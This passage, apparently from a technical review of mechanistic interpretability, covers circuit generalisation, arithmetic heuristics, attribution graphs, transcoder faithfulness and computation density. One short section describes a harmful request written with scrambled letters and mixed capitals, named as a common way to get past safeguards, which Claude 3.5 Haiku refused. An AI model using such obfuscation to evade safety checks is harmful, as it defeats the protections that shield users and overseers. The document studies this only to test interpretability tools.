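The third circuit is mostly the first two combined, though this can't be seen from its high scores. Of its connections, 28 percent belong to both single-task circuits, 15 percent only to the addition circuit, and 55 percent only to the entity-binding circuit.

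Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, which gave 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5 7B, the entity-binding circuit for prompts about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

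The 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because when only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may contain the other. A circuit counted as failing whenever it performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise, so some of the failures may be small.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models add and subtract by combining many small rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using the exact algorithms that exist for these operations. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts like "226 - 68 =".

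When Llama 3 8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. The multilayer perceptrons in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, are enough to do this. Each neuron becomes active when the numbers or their result fit some pattern, and then adds a fixed vector that can raise the logits of particular answers. The patterns include results within a range, results with a certain digit, numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided, and two identical numbers.

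When the model computes 226 − 68 = 158, a neuron in layer 24 activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. A neuron in layer 29 that responds to results divisible by 8 should stay inactive, as should a neuron in layer 30 that promotes 0 when the two operands are equal.

The range neuron alone can't separate 158 from the 30 other numbers it boosts. Suppose a second neuron boosts numbers ending in 8, a third boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and each neuron adds one point to the numbers it boosts. Then 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two. If the remainder neuron fails to fire, 158 ties with 168 and 178. If the last-digit neuron fails instead, ten numbers tie. The real model has many more neurons, which add different amounts, so losing one matters less.

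Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by ablating neurons. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on sums that fit the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and lowered it less on other sums. They also removed, for each sum, the neurons whose patterns matched it. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't match. The neurons that explain the answer therefore depend on the sum.

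In a comparison of 50 sums the model got right and 50 it got wrong, the wrong ones matched more heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of relevant rules did not cause the mistakes. But on those sums the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. A neuron may fail to fire on a sum that fits its pattern, or may add only weak support for the right answer.

This makes it hard to say how much the explanation covers. The researchers assigned a heuristic to 91 percent of the important neurons, but they required only a 60 percent overlap between the arithmetic problems that fit the heuristic and those that activate the neuron most strongly. A label can therefore be wrong about up to 40 percent of the problems it describes. The full circuit recovers 96 percent of the model's performance, but the researchers found and scored it on problems that the model answers correctly, so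 that figure doesn't apply to the 3 percent of additions and 16 percent of multiplications that Llama 3 8B gets wrong.

### Circuit stability and longer sums

If a model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of sums, its accuracy might vary with the mechanism. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a way to measure this. He divides a task into subtasks and gives every connection *e* a score for each subtask *s*:

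*c*ₛ(*e*) = average over *s* of [loss without *e* − loss of the full model].

Sun measures how similar two subtasks' circuits are with Spearman's rank correlation, *K*, which is high when both circuits rank the connections in a similar order. A model is *ε*-circuit stable if the average of *K*(*c*ₛ, *c*ₛ′) over randomly drawn pairs of subtasks exceeds *ε* for every way of dividing the task under consideration.

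Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. Grouping subtasks whose circuits correlated at 0.6 or more gave roughly five families. They consist of numbers of equal length, numbers that differ by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a one-digit second number. Sun also measured accuracy on 1,000 problems per subtask, including these:

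| Digits in first and second number | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 67% |
| 6 and 7 | 22% |
| 7 and 7 | 48% |
| 6 and 2 | 70% |
| 2 and 6 | 47% |
| 8 and 1 | 69% |
| 1 and 8 | 71% |

Length alone can't explain the first three rows, although longer sums are generally harder. Accuracy falls by 45 points when one number gains a digit, then recovers by 26 points when the other gains one too. Of these three rows, only the second is outside the equal-length family. Swapping the order of a six-digit and a two-digit number also changes the circuit family and the accuracy, although the sum stays the same. Sun concludes that the model has not fully learned that addition is commutative. In the last two rows, however, the circuits belong to different families but the accuracies are nearly equal, so no simple rule relates circuit family to accuracy.

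The number of families depends on the threshold. At a correlation of 0.4, all 64 subtasks form one family, and close to 1, each subtask is its own family. Most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79, so the count of five comes from a range where the count changes quickly. But Sun also made a two-dimensional map of the circuits without using a threshold, and the same groups appear there.

Using the same circuit on different inputs isn't always desirable. In expressions that contain only "not" and a truth value, parentheses never change the result. But phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, used significantly different circuits when Sun added them, and its accuracy fell by 40 percent. Once an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the result, so a model should process the versions with and without them differently. Phi-1.5 did, and its accuracy changed much less.

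In a third test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible, and step-by-step reasoning raised both accuracy and stability. Sun divided the questions at random, so the test measured consistency between samples rather than between kinds of question. All three results link stability to generalisation, but none of the experiments changed stability alone to see whether accuracy would change too.

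### The IOI circuit on altered prompts

The IOI circuit suppresses the repeated name, so it should fail when both names are repeated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested it on prompts that mention Mary twice, adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink, and on prompts that mention her three times. The table shows mean logit differences between the right and wrong names. The extended circuits are new ones the paper found for the altered prompts.

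| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

When the prompts are altered to repeat Mary's name as well as John's, the original circuit still chooses the right name, while the intact model becomes less certain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to an effect they call S2 Hacking, after the second occurrence of the subject, John. The circuit includes paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but none from the second "Mary". Mean ablation therefore removes the information that Mary has been repeated, leaving only John to be suppressed. One of the inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the intact model, but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated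 circuit. The mechanism that solves the altered prompts exists only when the rest of the model is ablated.

The researchers then examined the full model on the altered prompts and found no important heads beyond the original 26. The published circuit was missing only connections between them. Restoring ten connections for each extra "Mary" brought the circuits much closer to the full model, with 77 and 78 percent of its logit difference. The original 110 connections make up 92 percent of those in the first extended circuit and 85 percent of those in the second.

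The same heads can appear in a model's circuits for two prompts but do different things in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and compared both the heads and the signals they receive. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters according to whether the correct name comes first or second in the opening clause. The prompts used fifteen different wordings, but the circuits did not clearly group by wording within either cluster. In Pythia 160M, a model of similar size, the wording mattered more than the order of the names.

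One of GPT-2 small's main name movers works in both clusters but receives different information in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that the researchers' automated method describes as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, this name mover relies on more general signs of repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the clusters don't depend on them. If the clusters are right, a single IOI circuit combines two ways of finding the name, even on ordinary prompts.

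### Several circuits that fit the same inputs

When a circuit fails on new inputs, the model may have switched to another mechanism, or the circuit may have been wrong from the start, chosen from several that fitted the original inputs equally well. The second problem is called non-identifiability. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that can't be told apart using the available interactions with a model. Researchers can then have enough evidence to identify the class but not to tell which hypothesis in it is right.

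A small network shows how this happens. It has inputs *x* and *y* and four hidden neurons, where relu(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise:

*a* = relu(*x* − *y*), *b* = relu(*y* − *x*), *c* = relu(*x* + *y*), *d* = relu(*x* + *y* − 1).

The network outputs 1 if *a* + *b* + *c* − 2*d* is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When each input is 0 or 1, it computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Circuit P keeps only neurons *a* and *b*, and circuit Q keeps only *c* and *d*. Each circuit sets the other two neurons to zero.

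| Input (*x*, *y*) | Full network | Circuit P | Circuit Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

P and Q share no neurons, but each gives the correct answer on all four Boolean inputs, so if either is ablated, the other still gives all four correct answers. At (0.4, 0.4) only Q matches the network, and at (0, 3) only P does. The network applies the same formula to every input, so neither mismatch is due to a switch of mechanism.

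Trained networks can have the same ambiguity. In an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, several subcircuits give the right answer on all four Boolean inputs. Testing on more inputs doesn't always settle which subcircuit is best. In one version of the network, trained with almost no noise, one subcircuit matches the network better under small disturbances, while another matches it better on much larger inputs.

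Language models are far too large for anyone to list every subcircuit. Joshi and colleagues argue that an ablation experiment is evidence of what that ablation does on the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the behaviour has a unique location. Some failures to transfer between task variants may therefore come from an arbitrary choice among equally good circuits. Rai and colleagues estimated their noise by resampling test prompts, which doesn't measure how much a circuit would change if they repeated the search on new data.

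Their clustering experiment offers some independent support for separate mechanisms. They grouped prompts by which connections mattered in each prompt, without telling the algorithm which variant it came from, and then found a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the algorithm mostly put the two variants in separate groups. In four of those seven, different circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

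### Mechanisms that models reuse

However, there is good evidence that models widely reuse parts of their mechanisms, and some tasks show no split. Rai and colleagues studied sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated sequence, and found that all nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions across three models.

Models also share components between tasks. Nikankin and colleagues found three attention heads that Llama 3 8B uses for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One copies the first number to the final position, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. The important neurons overlap less. On average, two operators share 54 percent of the neurons important to at least one of them.

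Models of different sizes also share the general design. Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J all use a few heads to bring the numbers together and a small share of neurons to promote the answer. In Pythia 6.9B, the researchers tracked the heuristics from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The neurons that kept their roles until the end accounted on average for 79 percent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution at each checkpoint. But the finished model gets only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions right, and the ablation tests used problems it answered correctly, so the results show a stable mechanism for only a minority of problems.

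Reuse across languages is also partial. Franco and colleagues found that mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names. Within those groups, they clustered by language, because some of the signals between components were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and syntactic distance was 0.83, though four languages provide only six pairs to compare.

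## Explaining one prompt at a time, and the prompts that resist it

If a model handles versions of a task in different ways, a circuit averaged over all of them may describe none of them well. Researchers can avoid the averaging by explaining the model's behavior on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this and evaluated it mainly on an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024.

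The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Researchers don't have to define a task or write a dataset first, but the graph describes only that prompt. In a joint report by five organisations working on the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" as opposed to general algorithms. For example, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model computes *x* + *y* for any two numbers.

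### From a prompt to a graph

Researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder approximates a single multilayer perceptron. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the activation at one layer and can write to the approximated perceptron outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let *a*(*k*) be the feature strengths at layer *k*, and let *W*(*k*→*l*) contain the vectors that those features write to layer *l*. The approximate output of layer *l* is then

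*ŷ*(*l*) = Σ *W*(*k*→*l*) *a*(*k*), summed over all *k* ≤ *l*.

Training a cross-layer transcoder minimises the reconstruction error summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. Models often compute the same concept again in successive layers, and the transcoder can represent this with one feature instead of one per layer. The largest versions had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

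Substituting the approximate outputs for the real perceptrons gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, its most likely token matched the research model's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out easy tokens by using only passages that the research model continued correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59 percent for GPT-2. If the tolerance is agreement on the top token, coverage is a little over half at best, partly because errors in early layers make later ones less accurate.

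To explain a particular prompt, researchers correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which specify how much each head reads from each position. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors by which the model rescales its activations. At every layer and position, they then add back the difference between the perceptron's real output and the replacement model's approximation of it. Each difference appears in the graph as an error node, which influences other nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation.

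With these parts fixed, influences between features are linear. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the strength of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is a weight that is constant for this prompt. The influences on a feature add up to its total input before the activation threshold is applied. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", the graph has paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through features that promote that word's first letter.

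A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. To prune it, researchers rank nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and keep those that together account for about 80 percent of that influence. They then group related features by hand, since the dictionary often splits one concept across several features. Finally, they inhibit or strengthen groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

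### Completeness and replacement

The corrected model matches the original model's output by construction, so agreement on that prompt is no longer evidence for the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the influence in the graph comes from error nodes.

They use two scores, defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026). Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or the prompt's tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes, with more weight on those that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of paths from the tokens to the output that run entirely through features.

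To compute them, researchers take the absolute values of the influences on each node and scale them to sum to 1. If the matrix *A* holds these values, then

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

adds up the strengths of all paths of every length between each pair of nodes. The replacement score is the total influence of the token nodes on the output according to *B*. The rest of the influence starts at error nodes.

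Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model continues with "telephone".

| Type of transcoder, 10 million features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| One per layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

They present these graphs as representative. On their full set of 260 prompts, too, switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change of method.

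Path length may explain why the replacement scores differ so much when the completeness scores are almost equal. Suppose every node gets 80 percent of its input from features or tokens and 20 percent from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.80 at any path length, but the share of influence that avoids error nodes over *k* steps is 0.8ᵏ, which is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four. For another prompt in the paper, about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A difference of that size could produce most of the gap in the table.

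Later work has reached higher scores on other models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, achieves about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and the small model Llama 3.2 1B. But the scores depend on the prompts as well as the method. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose as conversations lengthened from two turns to four and then six.

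In larger models, the error nodes still account for much of the perceptrons' output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The method fixes the total number of active features per token and lets training divide them among the layers. It improved both graph scores, but its reconstructions still left 27 percent of the variance in the perceptrons' outputs unexplained. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer instead had the same number of active features, the unexplained share exceeded 40 percent in layers 15 to 19.

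A higher replacement score also does not always mean that the replacement model behaves more like the original. In the five-organisation report, the researchers fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to reproduce the model's output without error nodes. This brought the output closer to the original's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Both scores also count a feature as explained even if people have misunderstood what it represents.

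### Satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. The estimate is an informal judgement by the people who developed the method, about prompts they chose themselves, so the share could be higher or lower for prompts from ordinary users or from someone trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

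Lindsey and colleagues say that even the graphs in their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one study, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, and changing them altered the final word, which is good evidence that the model had planned the rhyme. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and the graphs can't show which.

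A completeness of 0.80 is compatible with success on a quarter of prompts. One reason is that only error nodes lower the two scores, although the explanation is also missing the fixed attention patterns.

### Answers settled by attention

The most instructive example is a prompt that researchers already understood. Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" promoting the output "Sally". This is correct but doesn't explain why the model read from that word. An induction head attends to it because it follows an earlier "Aunt", but the attention pattern shows only where the head attends, not why.

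The same thing happens when the answer is less obvious. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It leaves out the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct, because that step determines where the attention heads attend.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this step to the graphs. A head's attention score depends on the activation *q* at the position that reads and the activation *k* at the position it might read from. In a standard attention layer the score is *q*ᵀ*Wk*, where *W* is a fixed matrix for that head. Suppose an SAE decomposes *q* into features with directions *u*ᵢ and strengths *a*ᵢ, and *k* into features with directions *v*ⱼ and strengths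 *b*ⱼ. The score then becomes

Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ(*u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ), summed over all pairs *i*, *j*,

plus terms for the reconstruction errors and constant offsets. Researchers can rank the pairs by size to see which ones drew the head's attention. They also record how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this revealed both parts of the mechanism. First, at the word "Sally", some heads record that the previous word was "Aunt". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

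On the multiple-choice question, adding attention to the analysis showed that the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the words of option B. When the researchers suppressed these features on B and added them to A or C, the model's answer shifted accordingly. They still could not fully explain how Haiku recognised 1945 as the correct answer, because error nodes hid the information arriving from the question.

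Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended more strongly when the colour suited the fruit, and others when it did not. Changing the colour features that these heads used turned a "Yes" into a "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question, as one might expect.

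This version of the method also has drawbacks. It uses SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, because the alternatives accumulated more error. This means that influences passing through perceptrons are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt being studied. The method also doesn't automatically identify why a head didn't attend elsewhere, which can matter as much as why it attended where it did.

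Several other groups have since worked on explaining attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces an attention layer with many smaller components, only a few of which are active at a time. A team at Fudan University combined these components with transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users make the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention component, users can see which feature pairs caused it to read from a given position. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

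Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse. On ten attribution graphs for GPT-2, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90 percent of the influence between features. But the resulting graphs explain the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

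All this work suggests that the 2025 method failed on many prompts because it took attention patterns as given. The failure on "Aunt Sally" was a limitation of the tool, and researchers had explained the same behaviour in much smaller models years earlier. Kamath and colleagues report case studies but no new success rate, so it is unclear how many of the remaining three quarters of prompts their extension would explain.

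### Features that matter by being inactive

Attribution graphs normally include only active features. That keeps them manageable, since only about a hundred of the millions of features in the dictionary are active at each position. But a model may give an answer because a feature is *not* active.

Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they studied why Haiku answers some questions and declines others. Features for familiar people and things suppress the model's "can't answer" features, so Haiku answers when someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan. To explain why it answers, or why it invents an answer about a person it has little information on, researchers have to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a default graph doesn't contain those features.

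The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features that were active on either. This works if one already suspects what the model might have done differently. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider and no established way to choose among them. So a complete explanation of one prompt may require a second prompt, which brings back some of the choices that make circuits depend on their datasets.

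### A scrambled request

In the third kind of failure, the dictionary captures almost nothing about the input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a harmful request with scrambled letters and mixed capitals, a common way to try to get past a model's safeguards. Haiku refused. In the graph, features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

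They find this unsurprising, because the prompt is so unlike typical text that the transcoder was likely to approximate the model badly. Haiku evidently extracted enough from the letters to refuse, so the information was somewhere in its activations. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the method fails on unusual inputs. It does show that an explanation can fail on an input the model handles well, and on the kind of input where people would most want to know why the model refused.

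Error nodes also cause trouble on more ordinary prompts. In the five-organisation report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Anyone who looks at such a graph can see where it stops, but a graph made almost entirely of features can be wrong without any visible sign.

### Matching the outputs by different means

A transcoder learns to reproduce a perceptron's outputs, but it might compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues call the match between the two computations mechanistic faithfulness. They point out that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data could have learned a fundamentally different function, which would give wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

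To measure this, they disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way, holding attention fixed in both, and compared the changes downstream. One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity of the changes was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The agreement worsened with every further layer. The sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions, possibly because the replacement model keeps its rescaling factors fixed while the original recomputes them.

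Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but their responses to disturbances matched the model's slightly less well in direction and much less well in size. Researchers who judge transcoders only by reconstruction error could therefore choose one whose computation differs more from the model's.

The same paper also contains more favourable evidence. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influences that the graph predicted. The experiments in the case studies also mostly had the predicted effects, although they tested features in groups and at the layers where the effect was largest. Some of those successes were nearly guaranteed, because with attention fixed, an inhibited feature must have nearly the direct effect that the graph assigns to it. Only the effects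 further along a chain really test the graph.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined faithfulness at the level of single features. They asked whether a small change in input changes a transcoder's output in the same way as it changes the perceptron's. In Gemma 3 4B, the agreement came mostly from features that closely copy a single neuron. These features make up about half or more of all feature activity in the later layers of many transcoders, but are much rarer in early layers.

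The other features had a weaker connection to the model. When the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start, about 9,800 of the first transcoder's roughly 32,000 features had a close match in the second, and about 7,600 of those matched features copied neurons. A feature that disappears when someone repeats the training may still represent a real concept, but it is poor evidence of a specific step in the model's computation.

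Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from only the most active neurons and a small trained correction. These had lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, although they left more of the variance unexplained. A transcoder evidently uses some of its features to represent parts of the activations that hardly affect the output. But neurons rarely represent fine-grained concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, and their weaker activations often mix several meanings.

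### How cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders have a particular way of being unfaithful, which a small network makes clear. Its inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each 1 or −1, and it outputs 1 if *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences:

*e* = relu(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = relu(*b* − *a* − 1), *g* = relu(*c* − *d* − 1), and *h* = relu(*d* − *c* − 1).

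The second layer combines them into the output, relu(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), so the computation takes two sequential steps.

Only four of the 16 possible inputs give 1. A cross-layer transcoder can therefore use four first-layer features, one for each of these inputs, and let them write directly to the second layer's output. One of them is relu(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3), which is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. This account reproduces the output perfectly with no second-layer features. But it describes a lookup table, while the network makes two comparisons and combines them.

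Transcoders do learn such shortcuts. In an experiment with this network, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature, whereas per-layer transcoders preserved the second step.

The difference appears on an input outside the original 16. If *a* = 2, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, then *e* = 2 and the other three neurons are 0, so the network outputs 1. All four lookup features are 0, and the shortcut outputs 0. The two accounts agree on every training input but disagree here. Ameisen and colleagues warned that this could happen with a transcoder that has no training error.

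The training penalty encourages this. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty for an active feature depends on the combined length of all the vectors it writes. If a feature writes vectors of length 1 to nine layers, their combined length is √9 = 3, while nine separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 9. Using an existing early feature to write to one more layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there.

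Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a language model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph did not show this. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

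Zhuo and colleagues' results are compatible with such shortcuts on a larger scale. Their transcoder used 14.4 features per token in layer 16 but only 0.9 in the last layer, and earlier features partly reconstructed the last layer's output. Those earlier features may carry information that the model itself keeps unchanged, or they may bypass later steps.

This makes replacement scores harder to compare. Cross-layer transcoders score higher partly because their paths are shorter and so pass through fewer error nodes. The higher score reflects a real improvement if the transcoder shortened a path by merging repeated copies of one feature, but if it skipped a step, the score rises even though the explanation is less faithful.

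### Are some inputs harder for the model itself?

The failures so far have come from the tools. Some prompts might also be hard to explain because the model does more work on them. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's computation is needed to reproduce its prediction on each input.

They treat one run of the model as a graph. Its nodes are the activations at each layer and position, and its connections are the vectors that attention heads, perceptrons and the direct path between layers add to them. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million connections. An s-Trace approximates the subgraph with *s* connections whose next-token probabilities are closest to the full model's.

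Testing every subgraph is impossible, so Kervadec and colleagues use a greedy search. They score each connection by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of everything entering the same node. Starting from the last token's node in the final layer, they repeatedly add the highest-scoring connection that leads into any node already in the subgraph. After adding *s* connections, they set all the others to zero and run the model again.

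They measure the discrepancy by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are equal and 1 if they don't overlap. If the model gives two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the subgraph gives them 0.5 each, the distance is 0.2.

Kervadec and colleagues applied this to ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 40 words and 26 subgraph sizes. About 0.1 percent of the connections were typically enough to recover the top of the predicted distribution, including the most likely token. Subgraphs with 1 percent of the connections recovered the tokens that make up 40 to 60 percent of the probability. Recovering much more than 60 percent took about ten times as many connections.

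The smallest adequate subgraphs consist mostly of connections in the earlier layers, and they are similar across inputs. The subgraphs for two random passages shared about half of all the components that appeared in either one. Larger subgraphs include more attention in later layers, which refines the probabilities of less likely words.

To compare inputs, the researchers plotted the discrepancy against subgraph size for each passage and used the area under the curve as the passage's computation density. A high density means that the discrepancy stays large until the subgraph contains much of the model. Density correlated modestly with the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its prediction. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 across the ten models, with a mean of 0.22. Density also tended to be higher when the predicted word was rarer, and its correlation with word frequency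 ranged from −0.45 to −0.22.

Different models tended to have high density on the same passages, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models. This is good evidence that density depends on the text as well as the network, and in that sense some inputs require more computation.

Part of the link with uncertainty may come from the measure. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.98, a subgraph that gets this probability right can be off by at most 0.02 in total variation. If the model spreads its probability over fifty words, the subgraph has to get many values right to come as close. It is also unclear which subgraph sizes count most, because the paper describes the area as plotted against the logarithm of size, but its formula uses the size itself. If the formula is what was used, subgraphs with 10 to 100 percent of the connections account for nine tenths of the horizontal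 axis, and we can learn little from density about the small core that recovers the top word.

The search also gives only an upper limit on how many connections a prediction needs. Large vectors aren't always important, and Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a direct causal guarantee. A better search might find smaller subgraphs, and the reduction might be greater for some inputs than for others. Zeroing connections can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

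Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show that dense inputs are opaque, because it counts connections, while people understand a computation through its regularities. A thousand heads that all copy the same name would form a large subgraph that one sentence could explain. But the 0.1 percent of connections that recover the top word are no better understood than the rest of the model, because an s-Trace doesn't label them.

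Density might still predict where attribution graphs fail, since a transcoder has more to reconstruct when a prediction draws on more components. Kervadec and colleagues did not compare density with completeness or replacement scores, and doing so on the same prompts would test this directly. The scrambled request shows why density might not predict these failures, since an error node appears wherever the dictionary lacks the right features, however few connections the model used.

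## Features whose meaning depends on the input

Attribution graphs describe a model's computation in terms of features, so a reader has to trust that each feature's label means the same thing on every prompt, which it often doesn't. The rest of the input can change how strongly a feature activates, why it activates, or whether it activates at all on text that fits its label.

### Interference between overlapping features

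If models store features in superposition, some of this is unavoidable, because overlapping directions interfere. The smallest example has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions, with unit-length directions at 120 degrees to each other, so the inner product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. To read a feature, we take the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction and treat negative results as zero.

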